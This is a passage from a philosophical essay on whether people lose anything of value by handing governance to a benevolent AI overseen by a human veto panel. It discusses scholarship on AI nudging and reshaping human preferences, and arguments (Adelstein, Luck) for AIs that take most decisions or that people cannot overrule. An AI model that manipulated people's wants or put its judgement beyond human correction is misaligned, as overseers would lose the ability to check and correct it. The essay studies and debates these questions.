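2. If it does, giving it up may be a serious mistake.
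3. People should be able to reverse serious mistakes, including ones they have not yet recognised.
4. Therefore the power to correct includes the power to restore agency.

One could object that the threshold concerns the AI's mistakes, whereas a handover that people chose would be their own mistake. But the general case for correction was that it protects whatever turns out to be valuable, and it would be odd to leave out agency because humans gave it away. The philosopher William MacAskill reasons similarly about values in general. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he suggests that humanity could well spend many centuries reflecting before it takes irreversible steps, and should keep its options open until then. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions might become locked in during this century, which would leave much less time to reflect.

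Even a modest doubt can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agency has intrinsic value, and that if it does, each year without it reduces welfare by 10 units. A 100-year handover then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 × 100 = 200 units. If people were sure to discover the mistake after ten years and could undo it, the expected loss would be only 20, so the power to restore agency would be worth 180. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that they would ever discover it, that power would be worth 18, which might not justify maintaining human planners' skills. The argument therefore depends on people being able to recognise the mistake, and a long period without agency could make them worse at that.

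Irreversible losses are a harder problem for the argument. The threshold forbids a handover that people cannot undo but permits one that they can undo but don't. Someone born on the day of the handover might live to 80 without helping to decide anything public. If agency matters in itself, restoring it afterwards does not compensate that person. A defender could reply that this loss is irreversible and therefore forbidden, but a year of bad schooling is also irreversible, and a rule against every irreversible loss would forbid almost anything an AI might do. If "reverse" instead means ending the arrangement and repairing what can still be repaired, the threshold protects people's future agency but does not prevent them from spending years without it.

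Human control also does irreversible harm, such as the two extra road deaths a year, and the voters may be as wrong about the value of governing themselves as the defenders of AI who think it worthless. The reason to keep human control for now is that a town can hand planning to an AI next year, but may be unable to take it back once it has forgotten how to plan.

### When people accept their position

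None of this protects people who never object. Their acceptance might show that they have lost nothing, or it might be a result of the loss. Elster's *Sour Grapes* discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls the fox's preference adaptive because it has adjusted to what is possible. The fox is satisfied, but it would have been better off with the grapes. If people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did to them, and on the wants reading, an AI ruling them could hardly make a mistake.

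The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise a similar problem about people who have learned to expect little. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Her approach partly avoids paternalism because it aims to make people able to do these things without requiring them to. In the veto example, this would mean opening town planning to everyone and letting those who find it dull stay at home, so nobody would have to decide whether their boredom was authentic. But a defender of the sufficiency claim will ask why people should have an option they don't want, and the answer has to be that it matters for some reason beyond satisfying their present wants.

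Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, distinguishes adaptation from a considered choice. People sometimes deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances, as an injured runner might take up swimming and learn to love it. Colburn thinks this can support autonomy. Adaptation, however, depends on an influence that the person cannot be aware of while it works. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if it knew it believed this only because they were out of reach.

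This suggests testing the citizens' preference in the veto example by telling them how their lack of interest in politics may have come about, giving them a real chance to take part, and seeing whether they still prefer to leave things to the AI. Some will, and many people today would be happy never to attend a planning meeting. But the test requires that people be able to reopen the option of taking part, and the panel can't do that for them.

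Reflection can go wrong as well. Colburn cites the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and on reflection she wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. Her reluctance may be closer than her considered view to what she would choose for herself. Citizens who had learned from childhood that good people defer to the AI might likewise feel guilty about wanting a vote. But an outsider who dismisses their considered view as mere adaptation also denies them the authority to decide what counts as a mistake.

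### When the AI shapes what people want

An AI that runs schools and culture could change what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that this makes human intentions a poor standard for judging AI. Training an AI to win human approval rewards it for whatever people will accept, and simplifying their goals may be easier than solving their problems. People may also still feel in control after they have lost control.

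Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulation. A person repeatedly chooses among four options that pay the same in the long run. When only random influences shift how much the person values each option, the person usually keeps choosing all four over 10,000 rounds. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it predicts the person will value most, and slightly raises how much the person values it. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing a single option. An AI that has access only to the person's original values does less damage but does not prevent the loss of options.

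Such small nudges can matter because they all push the same way. Ten thousand random pushes of equal size mostly cancel out, typically leaving a value about 100 pushes from where it started. Ten thousand nudges in one direction, each 1/200 as large, move it by the equivalent of 50 pushes. The simulation shows how a small, steady influence could narrow people's choices, but it assumes that the AI always reinforces its own favourite, so it is not evidence that real systems do. The person also ends up with more total reward than without the AI. A defender of the sufficiency claim could therefore call the result an improvement, and nothing in the simulation contradicts this unless the lost options matter.

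Carroll and colleagues ask whose judgement should count when an AI can change what someone wants. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this now, but would be glad of it afterwards. Whether the AI changes him depends on whether it serves what he wants now or what he would want later.

| Whose wants the AI serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bob's wants at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
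| Bob's wants at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's wants at the start | Leaves him alone; but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and undo any change of heart |
| Only changes that Bob would prefer to inaction both before and after | Does nothing |

If the AI instead makes Bob indifferent to politics, he could be one of the citizens in the veto example. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. They note that the same mathematics can describe influence most people would welcome, such as good teaching, so we can't tell from the structure of the problem which changes are legitimate.

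Later work has tried to judge the influence directly. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI changes people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the system does not manipulate them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts people as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own or their actions go against their values, even if they could still have acted otherwise. By that standard, the panel could be disempowered while its switch worked perfectly. Telling an AI to preserve human power may not be enough either, since Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI designed to increase it might still manipulate people's beliefs. (How far chatbots already sway their users is a separate question, which experiments can help answer.)

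### People who never agreed

Even if one generation gives up its power after a full and honest debate, the next will have had no part in the decision. The first generation would remember planning its own towns, but its grandchildren would know only the AI's towns, so unlike the fox, they would have no earlier wish to suppress. Their contentment would be even weaker evidence that they had lost nothing, because they would have no other way of life to compare with their own.

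*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill and the movement around him for presuming to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from people now living, let alone future people. The same complaint applies to a generation that hands its descendants to an AI. If the complaint required everyone to consent to the institutions they were born under, it would count against democracy too, since nobody consents to being born in one. But a democracy lets later generations vote to change it. The grandchildren in the veto example could elect the panel, but if "mistake" had its narrow meaning, the panel could not return the power to plan their own towns. With the wide meaning it could, if they ever came to want that power, but the AI that ran their schools would have a good deal of influence over whether they did.

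## Thought experiments on whether directing one's life matters in itself

If people who have never governed themselves are content, that is poor evidence that they have lost nothing. Philosophers often test the value of agency with imaginary cases instead, in which life goes well under someone else's direction and the reader judges whether anything is missing. Such a case supports the view that agency is valuable in itself only if nothing else is wrong with the lives it describes. If the people are also bored, unintelligent or in danger, the reader may be objecting only to those problems.

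### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. He supposes that the despot provides good laws, fair courts, honest officials and light taxes. He notes that this assumes a lot, because the despot would have to follow every branch of administration in every district with only 24 hours in the day. He then imagines that the despot overcomes this difficulty, which leaves a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a passive people. An AI that can run many copies of itself does not have the despot's shortage of time, so the case fits AI better than a king.

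Mill's main complaint is that their minds would weaken. Few people take the trouble to think about public affairs when their thoughts can have no effect. Their sympathies shrink too, since someone with nothing to do for their country stops caring about it. Household business would keep some ability alive, and a few scholars would go on studying for pleasure, but Mill expected the nation to decline within a few generations. He thought that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy. On his account, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

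This is a claim about cause and effect, and an AI might be able to prevent the effect. Suppose the citizens in the veto example stay sharp and public-spirited by arguing about history, running football clubs and looking after one another's children. If their characters are as strong as anyone's today, the complaint no longer applies. Mill would have doubted this could last. He thought any real education makes people want control of their own actions, and pointed out that the Jesuits had taught the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy. But even if the citizens came to demand self-rule, their demand would not explain what was good about it.

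Mill also accepted temporary dictatorship, provided that the dictator used it to remove obstacles to freedom. Similarly, Chiu and Taylor argue in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that Mill occasionally supported undemocratic rule as a stage in which an enlightened despot cultivates the virtues that democracy needs. That fits the emphasis on character, although someone who valued self-rule for its own sake could also accept a delay to have more of it later.

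Two of Mill's remarks about benevolent despotism do not depend on the claim that it stunts people's character. He says that "a will not their own" decides everything for the people. This comes close to saying that self-rule is good in itself, but Mill does not argue for that view and goes straight on to ask what sort of human beings such a government would form. He also says that even if the despot allowed a free press and local self-government, the people would still be "legally slaves" of an indulgent master. This second remark is about domination, which is a separate objection to benevolent rule.

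### Nozick's machines

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two years, and remember nothing of the arrangement while inside. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel. (Researchers have since surveyed how many people really do refuse, and why.)

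Nozick suggested that people want to do things and not just experience doing them, that they want to be a certain sort of person, and that they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. The experience machine keeps experience as good as it could be but takes away nearly everything else, including real friends, true beliefs and any effect on the world, so the case cannot show how much of the loss is a loss of agency. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach inkblot because different readers find different arguments in it.

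Nozick's 1989 version of the argument includes a case in which only the truth is missing. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and that his wife and children love him, but they are all pretending. Few parents would want that life for a child, even though the man makes many decisions for himself.

Nobody in the veto example is deceived in this way. Their friends are real, and they know that an AI governs them. They can be brave or kind, climb hills and bring up children, but they cannot change a law or run a hospital. Someone could refuse the tank because they want to live in reality, and still be happy to live under the AI.

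Nozick's "result machine", a less famous machine in the same passage, is closer to the veto example. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If the user would have written a good law, the law appears. The machine removes only the work of bringing the result about, and Nozick found such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. But he gave the result machine only a few lines and never described how its users spend their days, so a reader who dislikes the idea may be picturing people with nothing to do. Refusing the result machine also makes the world no worse, since its users would have achieved the same things themselves, whereas refusing the AI in the veto example means being governed less well, since the AI governs better than people would.

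### Getting what one would have chosen

Amartya Sen, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, separates choice from outcome with a simpler story. Natasha wants to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians make her stay at home, she loses both the evening out and the choice. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but Sen says they have still violated her freedom.

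Natasha goes out whether she chooses to or the guardians order her to, so the outcome cannot explain what is wrong with the order. The wrong may lie in how the guardians treat her. Taking orders from people who can punish you is insulting and frightening, and Natasha could not have changed her mind if she had felt ill at the last minute. An AI that quietly provides what people would have chosen gives no such orders, so her case supports only part of the objection to such an AI.

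In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures from 1984, Sen treats well-being and agency as two ways of seeing a person, neither reducible to the other. A nurse who volunteers in an epidemic may end up worse off and still achieve what matters most to her. A report that the citizens in the veto example are healthy and comfortable therefore leaves out their agency, but this does not show that they have lost it. If the nurse's aim is that her patients recover, an AI that cures them has achieved her aim. She has lost something only if it also matters that she herself helps to cure them.

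The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky examines that further condition in *Free to Optimize* (2009). In his example, a powerful AI ensures that you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. On one view you made 99.975% of the money, but on another you made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn the rest. The table adds an AI that gives you $250 whatever you do.

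| What the AI does | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Gives you a flat $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |

If you work, you do the same job, receive the same gift and end up with the same money under the top-up as under the flat $250. The only difference is what would have happened if you had stopped working. As long as you do not know about the guarantee, your happiness and character need not differ either, so of these cases, this one best isolates whether directing your life matters in itself. Yudkowsky treats the effect of knowing about the guarantee as a separate danger, and mentions children who never become strong because they have a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

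People sometimes care about a difference between two identical series of events even if nobody will ever notice it, though a sceptic can say it is not worth caring about. For example, someone might be upset to learn that a friend would have dropped them if they had lost their job, even though they never lost it. Yudkowsky does not think the difference always matters. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether he or an AI found the cure.

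He proposes helping people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around, as they plan around gravity. Nobody would adjust the results for particular people. This makes the essay harder to use against the threshold, because the AI in the veto example could provide such a world. It could write a short, clear code of law and then leave people to steer their own lives under it, though they would have written none of the laws. One reader of the essay doubted that the rules people want could be so simple. If applying them took intelligence, people would still be living under another mind.

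Happiness may also influence the intuition. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that people are known to be happier when they direct their own lives, and that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. Someone with such memories may find it hard to imagine being directed by someone benevolent without being hurt.

### Are the people of the Culture pets?

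Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live for about 400 years in excellent health and lack nothing, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who musters the armies and defeats the White Witch while four human children follow along. He asks whether we wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth, technology and freedom without any Minds.

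The question rightly keeps welfare the same, but it mixes self-direction with status. Someone can envy a cleverer neighbour without having lost control of anything. One reader did not expect to be the main character in any story, with or without Minds, and saw no reason to care. Another pointed out that people with a broken tap call a plumber without worrying about their self-reliance.

A third recalled a composer in the novel *Look to Windward* who asks a Mind, an advanced AI, whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it argues that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and they compare composing with climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach. The comparison works for activities that people do for their own sake. It offers less comfort to people who are trying to achieve a result, such as a mountain rescue team that climbs for six hours to reach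 someone whom the helicopter has already collected.

A reader called Robin saw little point in Yudkowsky stating intuitions that most of humanity might not share. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how one could argue about things valued for their own sake, except by sharing the mental images that prompt the preference. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves him with nothing more to offer a reader who considers those images and does not feel the preference.

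A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* asks whether the people in Iain M. Banks's Culture are empowered, pets or both, since they have no actual power over the machine Minds. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* contains evidence for each answer. It says that starships do not need humans, whose status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* quotes a critic who observes that the Minds play out the main plot of the novel *Excession* over the humans' heads.

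But most of the Culture's people do not live on starships. Anyone can call a referendum on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war, and those that voted against it declared themselves neutral. Machines usually carry out the voters' decisions, and humans serve mostly as liaison officers. Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed "and very short".

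The Culture's people therefore have a say over more matters than the citizens in the veto example, but less power to correct mistakes. Nothing in Banks's description suggests that they could stop the Minds if the Minds ignored a vote. This makes them more like pets, which cannot switch off their owners. If the Culture seems demeaning because its people depend on the Minds' goodwill, a reliable off switch would remove much of the problem, and the threshold already requires one. The Culture supports the objection only for readers who would still think of its people as pets if they had the switch.

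### The case for judging power by its results

Instrumentalists about political power think it is worth having only for its results. *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just*, a 2004 essay by the philosopher Richard Arneson, defends this view. On Arneson's view, a vote is a small share of power over other people, because laws bind those who disagree with them. Nobody has a basic right to power over others, so this power must be justified by how well its use serves people's rights and interests. Democracy is legitimate if it does this better than any feasible alternative. If another system reliably did better, people who lost their votes could not complain that the loss was unjust in itself.

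On this view, the citizens who want to take town planning back from the AI are seeking both control over their own lives and power over neighbours who would rather keep the AI. If they take planning back, two of those neighbours may die on the roads each year as a result.

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal essay written while Adelstein was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. Adelstein wants people eventually to let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could be wiser, kinder and quicker than any human government. The AIs would first have to do well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and show that they were aligned, coherent, good at moral philosophy and willing to change their minds.

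One of Adelstein's replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans is that people already accept limits on who decides. They elect representatives, do not let children vote, and do not ask the public which cancer treatments to develop. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because voters can replace their representatives and children gain the vote when they grow up, whereas adults under the AI would never gain a comparable power to decide. Patients can also usually refuse a treatment they had no part in developing.

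Another reply is that if disenfranchisement is wrong, AIs with better moral judgement than ours will know it and will leave people more control. Mill similarly observed that a despot's subjects could escape the evils of despotism only if the despot refrained from using his power. But this reply shows only that a wise enough AI would avoid disenfranchisement if it were harmful, not that disenfranchisement is harmless. In a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

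The most ambitious reply comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so that keeping humans in charge would itself disenfranchise almost everyone. If AIs are likelier than humans to take those minds' interests seriously, handing AIs control could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a vote. Someone who thinks self-government is valuable in itself can still accept this argument, because something valuable can be worth giving up for a much larger benefit.

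This reasoning weakens the case for the threshold. Adelstein compares a human veto over a superior AI to letting a novice overrule the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The panel in the veto example would mostly make things worse, as the fallible judge does in the off-switch game once the machine is reliable enough. Adelstein does want an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But Carlsen and the novice both want to win, whereas people disagree about what town planning should achieve. A veto there may therefore express a different aim rather than worse judgement about how to reach a shared one.

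### Mistakes that humans make

The threshold concerns how people can correct AI's mistakes, but many of the mistakes worth preventing are human, as Owen Cotton-Barratt notes in *The last era of human mistakes*. He predicts that people will come to think it deeply irresponsible for public institutions to make important decisions without consulting AI. Those who refuse its advice will tend to lose power to those who take it. If people's power matters only because it helps prevent mistakes, the mistakes they make with it are a reason not to let them keep it.

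Cotton-Barratt does not conclude that they should give it up. In the future he describes, humans can still make the decisions, with advice, and may keep for themselves the question of what is ultimately worth valuing. They may also deliberately keep personal choices such as whom to marry, where to live and whether to have children. A commenter on the essay distinguishes a future in which human incompetence no longer matters from one in which humans can no longer choose what happens.

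People can keep control of government with less harm if they take AI advice. Suppose a government deciding alone would make 50 disastrous decisions in a century, the same government with AI advice would make five, and an AI deciding alone would make two. A complete handover would prevent 48 disasters, but advice would prevent 45 of them. Keeping human government with AI advice would therefore lead to three more disasters than a handover. That is still a lot of harm, and someone who thinks self-government has no value in itself should prefer the handover.

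Bentham's Bulldog argues that advice would leave some of the worst errors in place, because people ignore moral advice they find strange or inconvenient. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If an AI told humanity to take drastic action on behalf of wild animals, humanity would probably ignore it. This is a good argument against relying on advice alone, at least for anyone who trusts the AI's ethics more than humanity's.

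### What readers of the handover essay objected to

Most of the readers' objections on Forethought's newsletter are also about results. One reader argued that companies and states can rewrite an AI's values, so whoever controlled the AIs could capture every institution at once. Adelstein answered that such AIs would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that their owners could make them virtuous to encourage a handover, then seize control. Others doubted that anyone could permanently verify an AI's alignment, or trust the moral judgement of something that has no body and does not risk extinction. A Brexit voter, tired of hearing wrong explanations of that vote, doubted that enough data exists to know what ten billion people value.

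These may be excellent reasons to keep human power, but they would no longer apply if the AI proved secure, trustworthy and well informed. One reader came closer to a claim about intrinsic value by quoting the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who wrote that a marsh pheasant has to walk ten steps for a peck of food and a hundred for a drink, but would not want to live in a cage even if it were treated like a king. Zhuangzi's reason, though, is that the bird's spirit would not thrive, which sounds like a point about its welfare.

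Another reader thought the essay needed to distinguish agency over one's own life from control over society's biggest questions. Most people have almost no political power now, but they can still have agency in their own lives. They might have more agency under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius".

### Power over oneself

Arneson's argument depends on the same distinction. Its premise is that power over others needs a justification, which does not apply to a person's power over their own life. A ruler who chose everyone's jobs, homes and hobbies could not defend this by saying that nobody has a right to rule other people, since that claim, if anything, counts against the ruler.

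In the veto example, humans lose some roles that involve authority over others, such as making laws, sentencing criminals and running hospitals. They also lose much of their part in culture, which need not involve authority over anyone. A songwriter, for example, has no power over people who are free not to listen. Arneson's argument could justify handing the courts to a better judge, but it gives no reason to stop anyone writing songs, however much better the AI's songs are.

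Voting is harder to classify, because a law binds the people who voted for it as well as everyone else. In a town of 200,000, each voter has a tiny share of power over 199,999 other people, which fits Arneson's description. But the residents as a group are deciding about their own streets, whereas an AI that takes over is deciding for them. If all 200 people in a village agree on their own plan for the green, nobody is ruling anyone against their will, even if the AI has a better plan. Arneson's argument begins to apply once a villager objects, or once a child who never agreed to the plan breaks a leg on a badly placed step.

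The AI's power over others also needs justifying. An AI that governs better than the residents can justify its power by its results. If it governs only equally well, its results are no reason to prefer it. An instrumentalist could then toss a coin, while someone who thinks that self-government matters in itself would choose the residents.

### When everything else is equal

The hardest test of the intuition is a case where welfare, character and risk are all the same. Suppose two towns each want a new park. In the first, the residents discuss it for a year, with advice from an AI, and choose a design. In the second, the AI correctly predicts which design the residents would have chosen and builds it. Its residents know this and spend the year on other things that they enjoy just as much and that keep them just as sharp. The parks are identical, both towns have a working off switch for the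 AI, and neither town is in any danger.

Some people will still think the first town has something the second lacks. But the loss seems much fainter than in Mill's despotism or Nozick's tank, which suggests that much of the horror in those cases comes from stupor, deception and dependence. An instrumentalist can try to explain away the remaining sense of loss. People know from experience that those who take decisions away from them often abuse the power, and it is hard to stop feeling suspicious just because a philosopher stipulates that there is no risk. This explanation may be right, but the defender of agency can reply that people also learned to value friendship partly because friends are useful, which doesn't show that friendship is merely useful.

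Assuming equal welfare is also a problem, because some philosophers think that achievement and self-direction are part of what makes a life go well. If they are right, the residents of the second town can be equally well off only if they have more of something else to compensate. A fair test should therefore keep happiness and health the same and leave open whether anything else belongs to welfare.

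The intuition is much stronger about private life. Suppose the AI correctly predicts whom you would have married and arranges the wedding. Even if the marriage is as happy as the one you would have chosen, something important seems to be missing, because part of what people want from a marriage is to choose and be chosen. The AI cannot deliver the same result without the choice, because the choice is part of the result. The same is true of an apology or a promise, but much less clearly of a park or a sewer, though some people think a constitution is different when the people who live under it wrote it. The veto example leaves marriages alone, so the cases that most strongly support the value of agency are not the ones that count most against that example.

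Still, if the first town is even slightly better for having chosen its park, surplus power has some value and the sufficiency claim is false. But a slight value would not justify refusing a large gain, and even a far greater value would be outweighed on the scale Bentham's Bulldog has in mind, with billions of beings for every human. Most of those beings would live far from the town, however, and the essay suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

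## Freedom under a benevolent master

Even if an AI chose every park as well as the residents would have, it might still have the power to choose badly at will. Republican philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not a modern party) think that living under such a power is a loss of freedom even if nobody ever abuses it. Their standard example is a kind master's slave, who can do as they please only because the master allows it. Mill makes the same kind of objection when he says that a good despot's subjects remain slaves in law. His objection would hold even if they stayed as sharp and public-spirited as anyone.

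### What domination is

*Digital Domination* (2025) presents the modern version of this view as a reaction to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who divided freedom into two kinds. People have negative freedom if nobody interferes with them, and positive freedom if they have the self-control to live by reason. A slave whose master never interferes has plenty of negative freedom and may have excellent self-control, so neither kind explains what the slave lacks.

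Republicans say that the slave lacks protection from domination. In 1997 Philip Pettit, the leading republican philosopher, gave three conditions for one agent to dominate another:

1. It is able to interfere with the other's choices.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The choices are ones that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever interferes to consider what the people affected want or think. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking about politics but lets staff say what they like at election time. The employee can then speak, but only with the boss's permission, which Pettit calls latitude rather than liberty.

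Governments interfere with everyone, by taxing them for instance, but Pettit thinks a government can do this without dominating its citizens. Its power is not arbitrary as long as people can contest decisions that ignore their interests or ideas, and their challenges can change the outcome.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of someone else's power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether they have such a reason rather than on how they feel, a brave slave who feels no fear still fails it, while a timid citizen who feels afraid can pass. The citizens in the veto example could therefore be content and still lack freedom without noticing.

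### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI "friendly", so that it keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not make people free. They would be like pets with a kind owner, because a friendly AI could interfere in human affairs whenever it chose.

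Sparrow thinks an AI that interferes with people only when this is good for them is a benevolent dictator, and they still cannot resist it. An AI that asks people what they want and carries out their wishes, like a civil service, would be better. But Sparrow thinks listening is not enough, because a government leaves its citizens free only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, and their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

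Its builders might instead guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be an agent. A fixed idea of human interests might also be wrong, and no one could change it. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. Perhaps people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but Sparrow wants them to recognise this prospect as a threat and not a promise.

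A defender of the error-correction threshold can accept nearly all of this. Nobody can stop the AI Sparrow describes, so it fails the threshold. His argument is a good reason to insist on a working off switch, but it doesn't settle whether people who had one would be free.

### Would God be a master too?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps.

1. People should want to be free.
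2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If so, they should not want a friendly super-AI to exist.

The third step depends on the claim that a friendly super-AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck replaces the AI with God, meaning any being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, even one that never intervenes in the world. Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God, whose goodness gives people no control over what God does. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. It doesn't help to reply that God is incapable of wanting to do wrong. Believers usually think that God is still an agent, so an AI incapable of unfriendly desires might be an agent too.

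It seems to follow that people should hope God does not exist, so anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject one of the steps. A determined republican could accept the conclusion about God. One could also reply that people did not make God but can decide whether to make the AI, although Luck's argument is about what people should want to exist, whoever makes it. Luck also quotes a remark from Pettit's 1997 book that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state Pettit recommends.

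Luck rejects the first step by comparing two futures. In both, an AI helps humanity develop technologies that make people decadent and fearful, and humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as they can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to.

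Luck finds some support for this in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck grants that adults do not need looking after in the same way. The comparison shows only that domination is sometimes permissible. Luck does not claim that a friendly super-AI would be good overall, and is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of ruler.

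The example of the two futures is persuasive about stopping a massacre, but republicans have their own reasons to stop one group from enslaving another, though they would want the enforcer to answer to somebody. The example also doesn't show that the lost freedom was worthless. Luck says that the value of interfering must be weighed against the freedom lost, which would make no sense if that freedom had no value. Luck therefore conflicts with the sufficiency claim, which gives surplus power no weight.

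Luck's reply is of little use to defenders of the threshold for another reason. If a human panel could halt the AI, humanity could switch it off and go ahead with the attack. Luck prefers a guardian that people cannot overrule, at least when they are badly wrong, and the threshold forbids such a guardian.

### Does a working veto end domination?

Republicans have a good case that a veto can be enough for freedom. Pettit requires citizens to control those who govern them, by choosing who holds office and contesting what officeholders do. He does not require them to run hospitals, write songs or draft laws. If the citizens in the veto example could effectively challenge anything the AI did, they would not depend on its goodwill, however little else they did. Anyone who calls them slaves would then have to explain who their master is. On this view, freedom is much closer to Popper's power to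 dismiss bad rulers than to taking part in government.

On Pettit's account, however, controlling a state takes more than a switch. He describes three powers that could make a state a master, and ways to restrain each.

| Power of the state | How citizens could restrain it | What citizens have in the veto example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in against their will | A constitutional right to leave | Nowhere to go, if the same AI runs every country |
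| Picking on particular people | Laws that treat like cases alike, and independent courts | A panel that can halt unfair treatment, but courts that the AI runs |
| Imposing whatever general laws it likes | Elections, and challenges in the courts, in the media and on the streets | Elections to a panel that can block mistakes but not propose laws |

Pettit thinks a state does not dominate people merely because they have to live under some state or other, since that is a historical necessity. It would be harder to make this argument about a worldwide AI that people had recently chosen to build.

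Citizens will still lose some arguments. Pettit gives the example of people who learn that the government will build a prison behind their homes. Under a good enough system, they would have reason to think that this was just tough luck, because they shared control of the process behind the decision and it did not depend on officials' hostility towards them. In the veto example, the residents could be sure that the AI bore them no ill will. But the AI wrote the rules that put the prison there, and the officials they elected could change those rules only if the rules contained a mistake.

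Whether republicans can accept the threshold therefore depends largely on what counts as a mistake. On the objective reading, the AI has arbitrary power over everything its objective covers. If citizens can instead treat any unwelcome decision as a mistake and replace it, they may have all the control that Pettit asks for. Republicans could then accept a version of the threshold, even if citizens almost never used that control.

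### A hundred people with a switch

Even a panel with wide powers might not make everyone else free. Pettit wants any individual or group to be able to contest a decision, whereas in the veto example people have to persuade the panel to do it for them. If the panel serves eight billion people, each member represents 80 million. If one person in 10,000 had a serious complaint each year, the panel would receive 800,000 complaints, or about 22 per member every day. Many people would have no practical way to challenge the AI, even if the panel decided every case it heard correctly.

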